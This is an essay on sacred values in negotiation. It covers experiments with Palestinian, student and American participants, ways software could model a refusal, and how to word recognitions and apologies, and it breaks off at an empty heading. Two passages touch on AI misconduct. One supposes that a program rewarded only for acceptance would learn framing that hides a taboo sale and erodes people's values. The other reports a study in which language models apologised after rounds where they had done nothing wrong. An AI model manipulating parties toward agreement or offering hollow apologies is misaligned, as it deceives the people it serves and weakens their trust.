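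Some questions are better not asked. Sheikh and colleagues did not ask whether Palestinians could compromise on belief in God and his Prophet or on jihad against their enemies. Saying yes could have amounted to admitting heresy or treason, so asking would have offended participants and put them at risk. A mediator can assume that such values are sacred. Any system that stores answers needs the same caution, because a leak could endanger people who said they were willing to compromise.

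Another option is to look for indirect signs. In a survey of 555 Palestinian adolescents, Sheikh and colleagues found that those who held the right of return sacred felt 0.73 points closer in time, on a ten-point scale, to the Nakba, the Palestinian exodus of 1948. The researchers also asked participants whether they would leave during an Israeli invasion to make the pilgrimage to Mecca. Among those who held all three core issues of the conflict sacred, 75% said they would not, compared with 61% of the others.

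These differences are far too small to classify an individual. About 76% of the sample held all three issues sacred. If someone refuses the pilgrimage, the chance that they belong to that group rises only to about 80% (0.76 × 0.75 / (0.76 × 0.75 + 0.24 × 0.61)). A language model would need much stronger signals than these to infer a party's sacred values from how the party talks about history.

### Whether a refusal is a posture

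People who sincerely refuse a trade on a questionnaire may change their minds when questioned. Baron and Leshner suspected that many absolute answers were careless generalisations, like agreeing that all apples are red. They asked their 50 students to go back and imagine benefits that would make each forbidden act acceptable. The students thought of a counterexample for 53% of their refusals, but withdrew only about 10% of them.

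In a later experiment, participants had to find counterexamples for half the items, and the other half served as a control. Absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% on the first half and did not change on the control items. But the counterexamples people gave after an initial refusal mostly exchanged like for like, such as a few lives for many lives or one species for several. A person who would move some graves to save the rest from a flood has accepted a tragic trade-off but has not agreed to sell any graves. Baron and Leshner add that earlier questions in the experiment had described such exchanges, which may have suggested them to participants.

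Their results on risk do more damage to the idea of an absolute value. Forty-nine people played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, which might cause anything from a stomach ache to the extinction of several species. Some said a given harm was unacceptable at any probability, or that they would reject the wheat even without that harm. But they approved the wheat in 43% of those cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it in 7.5%. People who had not made the absolute claim approved it in 86% of cases at the lower risk and 34% at the higher.

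Baron and Leshner describe such values as "strong opinions, weakly held", and suggest that this kind of questioning could help in negotiations, as a sort of cognitive therapy. But their participants were mostly students and other volunteers answering hypothetical questions about policy. None of them had to defend a change of mind to their community, and the person asking did not represent an enemy. If a mediator asked a party to imagine an acceptable reason for giving up Jerusalem, the party could take the question as the start of an offer.

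In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (2009), Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues paired 212 business students to negotiate as a logging company and a Native American tribe with a claim to sacred groves. Before the talks, students in about half the pairs wrote as passionately as they could about the principles at stake, and the rest outlined their approach. If the talks failed, the dispute would go to court, where each side believed it had either a 25% or a 75% chance of losing.

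When both sides expected to win in court, talks failed in 21% of the pairs who had written about principles and in 4% of the others. When both expected to lose, the rates were 0% and 8%, not a significant difference. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that some values are "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people treat them as absolute if their position is strong enough to refuse a deal, but will otherwise trade them.

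The study's design weakens this conclusion. The students negotiating for the tribe used a score sheet that deducted 800 points for each grove they gave up and added 400 for each educational facility they gained. Two facilities made up for the loss of one grove, so a student who followed the sheet had to treat the groves as tradable. The poor alternative to a deal was a 75% chance that a court would let the company cut everything. Tenbrunsel and colleagues themselves note that someone who truly held the groves sacred might give up one to protect the other three.

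*Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) returns to the argument that limited resources force everyone to trade. It adds that most of the research involves low stakes, and that people must give way as the stakes rise. This seems right for public budgets, but it is less convincing for parties that already give up a great deal by refusing, like the Sioux.

Sheikh and colleagues reply that people have burned themselves alive and risked their families' lives for a nation or a god. Such cases prove that some people mean what they say, but not that most do. The backfire effect is a better reply, since added money should have pleased anyone holding out for a higher price. The refusals in Berns's auction also suggest that people mean what they say, since they turned down cash they could have kept.

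Baron and Leshner found that people make exceptions for tiny risks and for exchanges of like for like, and the field studies found that many will not accept material benefits for giving up a disputed issue. These findings are compatible, because the same person can do both. The burial-ground guardians who allow a road nearby, despite a minute chance of disturbing a grave, may still refuse any payment to let someone build over that grave.

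Mistaking a real refusal for a bargaining posture can do more harm than the reverse, because withdrawing the proposal does not undo the anger it may cause. A mediator who accepts a posture as a real refusal loses a possible trade, but the party can reopen it whenever it likes. So it makes sense to accept the refusal at first and invite the party to name its own exceptions, without trying to argue it out of the value.

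### How an ordinary preference becomes sacred

Even an accurate answer about what a party will not trade can go out of date. Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues propose in their 2012 paper that groups turn preferences into sacred values by making them part of rituals, as a religious ceremony turns water into holy water. Gandhi made salt sacred in his campaign against British rule. An outside threat should speed up the process, since threatened groups tend to hold more demanding rituals, through which members show their loyalty.

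The researchers tested this with 600 young Palestinians. Between 2006 and 2008, participants reported how often they prayed and attended a mosque, and whether they believed Palestinians must always fear for their safety. In 2011 they answered the questions about sacred values. For sovereignty over East Jerusalem, the link between ritual and holding the issue sacred was stronger among participants who perceived more threat (p = 0.004). The pattern was weaker for the right of return (p = 0.050) and did not appear for recognising Israel (p = 0.545). The analysis includes no earlier measure of sacredness, so it cannot show that anyone's view changed. Young people who already held these issues sacred may have prayed more and felt more threatened.

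An experiment with 56 people in New York gives some evidence that answering questions about religion first leads people to report more sacred values. Researchers asked them about 20 opposing pairs of statements, on subjects such as gun ownership and the death penalty. Those who first answered questions about their religious practice gave 15.9 sacred values on average, compared with 13.5 for those who answered them afterwards. The effect is uncertain, since the one-tailed p-value was 0.033, equivalent to a two-tailed value of 0.066. If it is real, putting questions about religion before questions about the dispute on an intake form could increase the number of refusals recorded.

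Reminders of the conflict had no such effect in the 2013 paper. Sheikh and colleagues told some participants that Israelis rejected Palestinian control of borders and airspace, and others that Palestinians strongly supported it. Neither message changed the share of participants who called the issue sacred. Those who did not hold it sacred ranked it higher after either message, while those who did barely changed their ranking. A sentence in a survey is a weaker threat than a bombing or an eviction, so this result does not rule out the broader theory.

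Values can also lose their sacredness, though Sheikh and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know how. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of feudal lords who ran short of money and sold ancestral land to capitalists. In the other direction, a man could pay someone to do his military service during the American Civil War, but by the First World War this was no longer acceptable.

A system should therefore date each refusal and ask again when circumstances change. The research suggests asking again after events such as an outbreak of violence, a new claim by the other side, or a religious leader's decision to take up the issue. How long an answer lasts in quieter times is unknown. The surveys on Iran's nuclear programme showed that newer issues need checking as well as old grievances.

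### From an answer to a model

Software has to turn a refusal into something it can compute with. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah describe a typical system, the Pocket Negotiator, in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023). It builds a preference profile for its user, estimates one for the opponent, and plots each bid by its utility to both sides. The paper analyses fairness in a normalised space where each party's worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1, so a slightly high price and the loss of a graveyard would both score 0 if each were a party's worst outcome.

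Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a preference ordering records what someone chooses but not why. A community might give a piece of land 60 points because the land is good for farming or because their ancestors are buried there. A mediator needs to know the reason to judge whether money could help. Edelman and colleagues also point out that nobody can ask about every comparison, so whoever picks the questions already relies on some theory of what values are. Someone who designs a form that asks only for points has therefore assumed such a theory before the party answers.

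An invented example best shows the difference between models. A developer wants to build on a community's burial site and offers a payment. The community gives the site 60 points and the payment 40, while the developer gives the site 80 and the payment 20.

A program that maximises a weighted sum of both parties' values can choose a deal that one party would reject. If a sale goes ahead, the developer gets the site (80) and the community gets the payment (40), for a total of 120. If there is no deal, the community keeps the site (60) and the developer keeps its money (20), for a total of 80. The program chooses the sale, although the community prefers no deal.

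A rule that no party may end up worse off would block this sale, because the community drops from 60 points to 40. But the rule protects the site only until the developer raises its offer. Suppose that points rise in proportion to the payment. The community's score then improves at any payment above 1.5 times the original offer, and the developer's at any payment below 4 times. The Nash bargaining solution, a common alternative to adding the parties' points, is the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over no deal. Here, that means selling the site for 2.75 times the original offer, which leaves the community 50 points better off and the developer 25.

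The program can instead apply a **hard constraint**, deleting every deal that transfers the site and searching among the rest. This matches what the community said, but the constraint needs careful wording. If it rules out any chance of damage to the graves, it blocks a road half a mile away, because a lorry might crash through the wall. It may even rule out doing nothing, since a flood could also damage the site. Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment suggests that many people with absolute values do not intend so strict a rule.

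A limit on risk solves the problem for a single decision but not for a long series. Baron and Leshner point out that applying a policy repeatedly turns a probability into a frequency. If the limit allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage for each building permit, and the town issues 500 permits with independent risks of that size, the chance of damage at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The community would have to set a limit for the whole programme, or rule out particular acts, such as digging inside the wall, and accept the small risk that remains.

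Constraints can also leave no possible deal. If the other party is a congregation whose faith requires a temple on the same spot, one constraint forbids building there and the other requires it, so no plan satisfies both. In a large group, a single member's absolute objection can also rule out every plan. When no plan is left, a program should report which constraints conflict and let the parties decide what to do, because quietly relaxing one would mean choosing whose sacred value to give up.

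People may be able to handle such conflicts. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes. When both programmes involved protected values, participants thought in 66% of cases that cutting either one would not be immoral. But each participant was weighing two values of their own, and the choice may be much harder for two communities that each hold only one of them.

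A **lexical order** ranks deals by the sacred issue first. The community compares two deals by how much of the site each preserves, and considers money only if they preserve the same amount. Unlike a hard constraint, a lexical order still ranks the options when all of them do some harm. If a river is washing the site away and no plan can save all of it, a constraint that the whole site be preserved rejects every plan, while a lexical order picks the one that saves the most.

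No ordinary utility function can represent a lexical order when both issues vary continuously. Suppose the preserved share of the site can take any value from 0 to 1, and each share can come with a deal that pays nothing or one that pays a dollar. The community prefers the dollar, so for each share the function must give the second deal a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. A larger share always beats a smaller one, so gaps for different shares cannot overlap, and each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains. There would then have to be at least as many fractions as values between 0 and 1. But there are fewer, because the fractions can all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on while those values cannot, so the function cannot exist.

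Methods that add or multiply utilities then have no utilities to use. A programmer can still assign numbers if the site is either saved or lost and payments have a maximum. If payments are never worth more than 900 points, giving 1,000 points to saving the site always ranks it above any payment. So does giving it 10 million, and the community's preferences provide no reason to choose one number over the other.

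The choice can still decide the outcome. Suppose that without a deal the site is lost and neither party gains anything. Plan A saves the site and gives the developer 1 point. Plan B loses the site but gives the community 900 points and the developer 5,000.

| Points for the site | Sum, plan A | Sum, plan B | Product, plan A | Product, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 5,900 | 1,000 | 4,500,000 |
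| 10,000,000 | 10,000,001 | 5,900 | 10,000,000 | 4,500,000 |

Both methods result in giving up the site with 1,000 points and saving it with 10 million. The programmer who picks the number therefore settles the dispute, even if they think they are filling in a technical detail.

A lexical order also lets trivial differences in how much of the site is preserved override everything else. If one plan preserves 99.999% of it and another 99.998%, the first ranks higher even if the second would pay for a school. When an issue varies continuously, exact ties are rare, so money would hardly ever affect the ranking. The community could avoid this by defining what counts as full protection, but then the standard is either met or not, and the order works much like a constraint.

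**A preference that depends on the deal's framing.** The first three models assume that adding money never makes a deal worse, which the 2007 experiments contradict. If a deal gives up the site, a weighted sum and a lexical order both rate it higher when it comes with more money, and a hard constraint rules it out equally at every price. To represent the experimental results, a model has to let the value of a payment depend on what it is for, which fits Baron and Spranca's emphasis on the transaction itself.

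Let s be 1 if the community keeps the site and 0 if it does not, and let m be the payment as a multiple of the developer's first offer. The weighted sum gives the community 60s + 40m points. The new version is 60s + 40m − 70m(1 − s). The last term is zero when the community keeps the site, so each unit of payment for using a nearby field still adds 40 points. If the community gives up the site, each unit of payment lowers the total by 30 points, because it adds 40 and subtracts 70.

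To turn these scores into a chance of acceptance, let d be the deal's score minus the 60 points the community has without a deal, and let the chance be 1/(1 + e^(−d/20)). This standard curve gives 50% when the deal and the alternative score the same. For deals that give up the site, the two models make opposite predictions:

| Payment | Chance of acceptance, weighted sum | Chance of acceptance, with the added term |
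|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| First offer | 27% | 1% |
| Twice the first offer | 73% | 0.2% |

The numbers are invented, and real ones cannot come from the 2007 experiments, which did not measure acceptance or vary the size of the benefit. The penalty would also be wrong for people who are not absolutists. A builder can use the added term as a warning about which direction to avoid, but should not trust its predictions about particular offers.

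The framing of an offer involves more than whether it includes money. Jonker and colleagues imagine a well-off negotiator who offers a poorer one a deal that favours the poorer side. The poorer party rejects it because their pride is hurt and they want an equal exchange. The software can show that they turned down a bid worth more to them, but the well-off negotiator learns why only by talking to them. The two settle after the negotiator adds a job that the poorer party can do in return. This hypothetical case shows how a score for what each side receives can miss what the exchange means to them.

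A model of framing can also be misused. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade when someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. For example, people object less to a market in human organs if they believe that it would save lives and that desperation would not force poor people to sell. Some of this is honest persuasion, because those facts bear on whether the market is acceptable. But a program rewarded only for acceptance is rewarded as much for wording that hides a sale as for finding a deal that involves no sale.

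### What to write down

For most disputes, a constraint on acts is probably the best starting point, with a weighted sum for the deals that remain and a ban on attaching payments to the protected issue. This follows from studies of people and from the arithmetic above, and has not been tested as a design. The program also needs the party's own words, since a bare constraint leaves out the reason for it. Edelman and colleagues warn that plain text has the opposite weakness, because it has no fixed structure for a system to reason with. An entry for the burial site could keep both:

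| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal, in the party's words | "Our grandparents are buried there. We will not sell them." | Keeps the reason, so that nobody later reads the refusal as a high price |
| Excluded acts | No digging, building or transfer of ownership inside the old wall | Tells the program which deals to delete |
| Accepted risk | Roadworks outside the wall may go ahead if an archaeologist is present | Stops remote dangers from blocking every plan |
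| Exceptions the party has offered | Families may move graves that the river threatens | Records an exchange of like for like without implying a price |
| Payments | Allowed for the use of other land, and not in any clause about the site | Keeps a welcome payment from becoming an offensive one |
| Speaker | The village council, after a meeting with the families | Shows whose refusal it is and who could change it |
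| Date and review | March, or sooner if the developer brings in machinery | Prompts a new question when a threat may have changed the answer |

The party should check the entry before the program uses it, and should decide who else may see it. Jonker and colleagues note that negotiators usually keep their preferences private and sometimes misstate them, because they fear exploitation or want more than a fair share. An opponent could use an honest list of sacred values to see where a threat would hurt most. A mediator can lower that risk by telling the other side only which acts are excluded, which it needs to know to make a proposal, and keeping the reasons and exceptions confidential until the party agrees to share them.

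## Composing an offer that touches a sacred value

Atran and Axelrod reject what they describe as the usual advice, which is to leave sacred issues until last or to get around them with a large enough material benefit. The surveys in the West Bank and Gaza are good evidence against offering a large benefit. They provide much less evidence about timing, because participants read whole deals and nobody varied the order in which the issues came up.

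### When to raise the sacred issue

The evidence for raising it early comes mostly from interviews. In February and March 2007, the researchers put versions of their survey questions to leaders of Hamas, Fatah and Israel. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) reported this work to a scientific audience.

Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the interviewer added substantial American aid for rebuilding, he answered more sharply, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He said that an apology would be important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, answered "OK, but" to a two-state deal in which all major Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to an independent state in the region.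 He said the Palestinians would have to prove they meant it by changing their textbooks, and the border would have to move so that shoulder-fired missiles could not reach Ben Gurion Airport.

The leaders reacted to money much as their publics had. Unlike their publics, they saw a symbolic concession as the condition for starting serious talks about material issues. Ghazi Hamad, the spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said Israel should first apologise for 1948, and then the two sides could negotiate over the right of return.

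These answers are limited evidence. Abu Marzouk heard one version of the deal after another, so he could see what the interviewer was comparing. The team briefed staff of the US National Security Council that same March, and a politician has a reason to present a demand as a principle when talking to people with such access. The answers also weren't binding, and Netanyahu later returned to power and came to reject a Palestinian state altogether.

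An early gesture can also hurt the leader who makes it. After the Camp David summit of 2000, the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, was ready to express regret for the suffering of Palestinian refugees. At Taba in January 2001, Israel showed it was willing to accept some responsibility and let a limited number of refugees return. In response, Palestinian negotiators played down their demand that Israel accept full moral and legal responsibility. But Barak lost office, and his successor wanted different terms. Atran and Axelrod wonder in a footnote whether the apology reduced Barak's support, and suggest that leaders may have to sound out their own public before making such a gesture.

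This suggests raising the issue early but in private. A mediator could open by acknowledging what each side holds sacred and promising that no later proposal will put a price on it. The parties could then work on water or roads while a few trusted people negotiate the wording of a statement of recognition. No experiment has compared this order with the alternatives.

Leaving the sacred issue out can work when the parties can agree on what each will do without agreeing on who is right. An adviser to the Hamas prime minister told the researchers that his movement could renew a truce with Israel indefinitely without recognising it. He compared this to the Irish Republican Army's permanent armistice with Britain, whose sovereignty over Northern Ireland the group still denied. Many Israelis suspected that Hamas would use such a truce to prepare an attack, and the attack it launched in October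 2023 makes that suspicion much harder to dispel. An agreement that leaves the sacred question open therefore needs terms that each side can check, such as limits on weapons.

### Matching one concession with another

Besides the painful concessions that made absolutists less angry in the 2007 experiments, Atran and Axelrod recommend gestures that mean a lot to the other side but little to one's own. In 1971 an American table tennis team visited China and lost match after match. Americans saw table tennis as a basement game, but it was a matter of national prestige for China, so the United States could show respect while giving up very little. Using a people's own name for itself or its state is a similar courtesy.

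The 2007 experiments did not test these gestures. A small courtesy may get two governments talking, as the table tennis apparently helped to do, but a mediator has no experimental evidence that it would make the loss of a holy place more bearable.

An outsider can easily misjudge how much a party would be giving up by making a concession. Letting Muslim girls wear headscarves in French state schools touches an idea of equality that goes back to the Revolution, in which pupils set aside religious distinctions at school. Most Americans would consider this a small concession, since American schools already allow headscarves. A language model trained mostly on American writing could make the same mistake, so the mediator should ask the party that would make the concession what it would be giving up.

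Leaders can defend a politically difficult gesture at home more easily when the other side makes a similar one. Israel's education ministry once approved a textbook for Arab third-graders, but not for Jewish pupils, that described the 1948 war as a catastrophe for many Palestinians. Giving it to Jewish pupils too would have been a stronger but riskier signal, because it would have challenged the national story that most Israelis learn. Atran and Axelrod suggest that Palestinians could respond in kind by removing references to Jewish treachery from their own textbooks.

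An exchange like this is a tragic trade-off, which people tolerate better than a taboo one. A mediation program should still avoid scoring the two gestures against each other. The parties can say whether they accept the pair, and a score would invite each side to complain that the program had undervalued its history.

### Rewording a sacred claim

People seldom agree to abandon a sacred value, but they disagree all the time about what it requires. Orthodox and Reform Jews both keep the Sabbath holy and dispute whether one may drive on it. Atran and Axelrod propose several ways to use this flexibility:

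| Method | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop an outmoded claim | A party renounces a statement its leaders no longer believe | Hamas could disown *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, the antisemitic forgery that its 1988 covenant endorses |
| Use ambiguity | The value stays, but it applies to less | Palestinians could take "Jerusalem" to mean its Arab suburbs and part of the Temple Mount |
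| Shift the context | Another value or a later date becomes the relevant one | Stalin moved the worldwide victory of communism into an indefinite future |
| Set a provisional priority | One sacred value waits for another | David Ben-Gurion accepted a Jewish state without Jerusalem in order to have a state at all |
| Narrow the blame | One side stops holding the whole of the other responsible | In 2008 Israel could have blamed only Hamas for rockets from Gaza, instead of Fatah as well |

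The essay draws these methods from history and conversation, and nobody has tested them against one another. The advice about outmoded claims has since been partly tried. In 2017 Hamas published a new statement of principles that left out the *Protocols* and said that its conflict was with Zionism, not with Jews because of their religion. No breakthrough followed, and opponents could dismiss the change as cosmetic because Hamas had not formally revoked the old covenant. A clear renunciation might have done better, but the method is less useful than it sounds if it works only when the other side already believes the speaker. John Alderdice, a mediator in Northern Ireland, told Atran and Axelrod that this kind of change took nine years of back-and-forth there.

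Their main example of ambiguity is the surrender of Japan in 1945. The US government had promised its people and allies that it would accept only unconditional surrender, and many officials wanted to execute Emperor Hirohito as a war criminal. Advisers including the anthropologists Ruth Benedict and Margaret Mead argued against this because the Japanese regarded him with religious awe and might fight to the death to save him. On 10 August, Japan offered to surrender if the emperor kept his prerogatives. The American reply neither granted nor refused this condition. It placed the emperor under the authority of the Allied commander and left Japan's eventual form of government to the Japanese people. Japan surrendered, Hirohito kept his title and liberty, and the occupiers used his standing to strengthen moderate politicians.

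That same week, the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan, which a blockade had already left short of food and fuel. Any of these could explain the surrender. The emperor does seem to have mattered at the end, because keeping his position was the only condition Japan's government still attached to surrender after both bombs. The ambiguous reply probably removed a last obstacle for a country that had already lost. Mediators usually work with parties that have a tolerable alternative to a deal, so the Japanese case is weak evidence about whether ambiguity would move them.

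### Wording a recognition or apology

West Germany's approach to Israel in 1951 is a better test, because no army was forcing Israel to agree. Israel had been in severe economic difficulty since its founding in 1948, but neither it nor the World Jewish Congress would ask Germany directly to pay for the murdered Jews' property, because they found any official contact morally abhorrent. A boycott became harder to sustain as the Western powers accepted the new Federal Republic. Israel then insisted that Germany publicly express contrition before they discussed any sum, and the two sides negotiated the text. On 27 September the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told parliament that Germans were aware of the immeasurable suffering of the Jews under Nazism. After talks, Germany agreed in 1952 to pay Israel three billion marks, mostly in goods.

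Need could explain much of this. Israel was close to bankruptcy, and Adenauer wanted his country to regain its standing in the West. Israel had also asked the occupying powers in March 1951, before the speech, to obtain $1.5 billion from Germany, and the speech itself promised material amends. But if Israel had wanted only the money, it would have had no reason to hold out for a declaration. The demand suggests that the declaration, unlike the payment alone, made it possible for Israeli leaders to accept German money without seeming to sell forgiveness. It did not win over everybody, and protesters stoned the Israeli parliament building when the talks were debated there in January 1952.

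Several later apologies failed. In 2004 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, offered his "deepest apology" to the Iraqis whom American guards had abused at Abu Ghraib prison, then blamed a few individuals and called their conduct un-American. Many in the Arab and Muslim world dismissed this as insincere. In 2000 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, seemed to apologise to Iran for past offences, but she also complained that unelected people controlled the country's army and courts. A former Iranian diplomat said Iran's leaders took this as a call for a coup.

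Atran and Axelrod conclude that an apology must be sincere and unqualified, but Adenauer's speech was heavily qualified too. He said that the overwhelming majority of Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. Atran and Axelrod themselves call this half-hearted, because most Germans had at least acquiesced. If people judge sincerity by whether an apology worked, a drafter cannot use sincerity to predict which apologies will work. Two visible differences are more useful: Israel had negotiated over Adenauer's text before he spoke, and Germany then acted on it.

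Even a well-received apology may achieve only part of what its author wants. In *When the Underdog Apologizes* (2026), participants who received an apology from representatives of the Roma, the less powerful group in a historical conflict, trusted Roma more than participants who received none (2.85 against 2.56), but were not significantly more forgiving. That result might satisfy a mediator who needs enough trust to start talks, but not one who has promised reconciliation.

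Suppose the developer in the earlier burial site examples has already sent in surveyors. "We regret any distress our survey may have caused" leaves open whether anyone did wrong. If the developer instead says "We sent machines into your burial ground without asking you. We were wrong to do it, and we have withdrawn our application to build there," it names the act, gives up something it wanted, and asks for nothing in return. If the next sentence proposes a meeting about land prices, readers will probably take the apology as a sales technique. The mediator should show the draft privately to people the community trusts before anyone publishes it.

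### Where material help can still enter

*Sorries seem to have the harder words* (2025) reviews evidence that, in everyday disputes, people find an apology more sincere when it comes with compensation, because words alone are easy to offer. This need not conflict with the backfire effect, because the payments have different purposes. A party who pays compensation acknowledges that the recipient was wronged and tries to repair the damage, while the benefits in the 2007 deals were rewards for giving up a claim.

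The same payment can be taken as compensation for a loss or as the price of something sacred. Palestinians who objected to large payments for the families of suicide bombers told interviewers that a small payment was acceptable for the loss of a wage earner or a house demolished by Israel, but that a larger one would make the bomber look as if he had acted for money. Abu Marzouk would not sell the right of return, but he still wanted something done about the lost houses and land.

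How the payer describes the money also matters. In 1995 Japan set up a fund for women whom its army had forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War, but stressed that the money came from citizens, not the government. South Korea and Taiwan rejected the payments and accused Japan of avoiding moral responsibility. Describing the money this way let the government avoid the admission of responsibility that the recipients most wanted.

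Aid with no stated conditions can also look like a purchase. After the 2005 Kashmir earthquake, villagers told Atran that the United States was trying to buy their support, and they cited the American helicopters dropping supplies and the American aid agency's signs as evidence. They praised the hundreds of Cuban doctors who treated patients in remote villages and left without making speeches. Atran interviewed the villagers after the fact, and they may have already disliked the United States. By contrast, Indonesians' opinion of the United States rose markedly after American relief for the 2004 tsunami.

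A drafter can check an offer's description by asking if the recipients would still get the benefit while keeping their sacred claim. If the developer would repair the community's road anyway, the repair is help or restitution. If the offer lapses when the community refuses to sell the site, it is a price, and calling it a heritage fund only delays people noticing. This rule is an inference from the cases. Software can apply it by searching a draft for any clause that makes a benefit depend on giving up a protected item.

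### Using a sacred value for one's own ends

An offer that touches a sacred value can anger people, but it may also weaken their commitment to the value. In *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, Ruttan and Nordgren (2021) ran seven studies with 2,785 participants on what happens when people see someone use a sacred value for profit or reputation. In six of the studies, observers afterwards held the value less sacred. In two they were less willing to donate to related causes, and in the seventh they were less resistant to trading the value away.

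In one study, people respected Earth Day less after seeing a "Happy Earth Day" post from NASCAR, the American stock car racing organisation, than after seeing a similar post from a conservation group. *Instrumental use erodes sacred values* (Ruttan, 2021) describes another study, in which participants read a fictional report that many organisations were running environmental campaigns for profit, and then gave less readily to an environmental cause. The University of Toronto press release *Using social values for profit cheapens them, a new study cautions* (2021) describes a study of the National Football League, which had taken money from the US military for patriotic displays at games. People who knew about the payments cared less about such displays.

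Ruttan and Nordgren explain this as a shift in norms. A company's Earth Day post appears to support the value, so people don't get outraged and defend it as they would against a taboo trade-off. Without that outrage, they gradually come to think that using the value for profit is normal.

The participants were observers of organisations, and nobody asked them to give up land or a holy place. We don't know whether a moral absolutist in a violent conflict would react the same way. The result still matters to a mediator, because the people affected don't complain about the damage it describes. A program might learn that "your ancestors would have wanted peace" gets signatures, and repeat it in every draft. Its users could become more willing to trade the burial site, and a system that counts agreements would record this as success.

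Ruttan recommends that organisations make real sacrifices for the values they invoke, citing Patagonia, a clothing company that discourages customers from replacing its jackets and offers to repair them. In Ethical Systems' *The Psychological Cost of Companies Sounding Ethical for Money*, she said of companies with an intense commitment that "we might not see this effect". This is her expectation, but it agrees with the peace-deal experiments in favouring gestures that require the speaker to give something up.

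### When AI writes the words

An apology can publicly commit its author to an admission that their own side resents. It can also take effort and thought to write, and AI removes most of that work. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, argue that people use laborious acts such as writing to judge what others think and want, so making writing easier can hinder cooperation.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested how an AI label changes the meaning of an apology. Participants read a message from a fictional friend after a neighbourhood event had gone badly, and some saw a note that AI had helped to write parts of it. All participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person (w) and a cold person (c) would be to write that way, and the researchers calculated w/(w + c). A score of 0.5 means the message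 is no evidence of the sender's warmth or coldness. In an invented example, an apology rated 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one scores 0.8. If the label changes those ratings to 7 and 4, the score falls to about 0.64. The label also lowered the score in the study.

The AI-assistance label also made the sender of an accusation seem less cold than someone who had apparently written it alone. In the second of the two studies (399 participants in total), the label lowered warmth ratings for thanks and apologies but not for boasts and blame. So AI help makes an apology weaker evidence of goodwill, but not evidence of ill will. In the first study, ChatGPT generated both the labeled and unlabeled messages, so writing quality cannot explain the difference.

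Other experiments mostly agree. Lim, Hong and Schneider (2025), in *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, gave 464 people apologies for a crisis and found that those with a human author seemed more sincere. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) report an "AI penalty" both for messages that AI wrote entirely and for those it only helped write. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), many readers gave the loss of a human touch as their reason.

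Two studies found exceptions. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (2025) found that telling people a partner had used AI to write a message did not significantly change how much they trusted that partner. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) found that readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, though labelling each reply as AI or human cut the gap from 0.83 points to 0.38. But these readers were judging how caring a reply was, and an apology also needs the wrongdoer to accept blame, which an AI system cannot do on a party's behalf.

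None of these experiments tests an apology for violating a sacred value. They concern everyday mishaps, corporate crises and messages between strangers, where effort may be most of what the apologizer gives up. A head of government who admits a historic wrong faces a political backlash no matter who drafted the speech. AI authorship may therefore matter less in such cases, but it could also matter more if survivors feel that their dead deserved the speaker's own thought.

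A speaker could avoid the penalty by not mentioning AI's help. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 people emails and told some that the sender had written them, some that AI had, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing about AI. People who knew that AI had written the message judged the sender much less favourably. Those who were told nothing judged the sender just as favourably as those who knew that a human had written it, even though 46% of the participants had used AI for their own messages in the previous two weeks.

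Zhu and Molnar compare this with what a consistent reader would do. If a human-written message earns 6 points and an AI-written one 3, a reader who thinks each equally likely should give 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. Even participants who heard that AI might be the author formed better impressions than this calculation justifies. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes a second experiment with the same result, in which a perceived lack of mental effort and true feeling explained the penalty for AI-written messages.

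This trust is not safe to rely on in a serious conflict. Participants had no reason to investigate an ordinary email, but an adversary's journalists and politicians will look for grounds to reject an apology. If they discover hidden AI use, the apology may look effortless and deceitful.

Limited help from AI seems safer. Zhu and Molnar cite work by Glikson and Asscher in which AI did less harm to an apology when it was used only for translation or grammar. But the University of Guelph describes research in which people rated senders as less moral and less warm even when the senders had openly worked with AI on an apology note. A sensible division is for AI to point out evasive phrases in a draft and explain how the other side may read them, while the speaker writes and delivers the final words.

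AI drafters may also apologise too readily. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had language models play a game in which each player could cooperate or defect, and recorded when they apologised. Claude apologised most often after rounds in which it had cooperated, and so had nothing to apologise for. When the models could attach a payment, they paid only after rounds in which they had defected. A mediator should ask what a drafted apology admits and gives up before treating it as a concession.

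### Whose offer it appears to be

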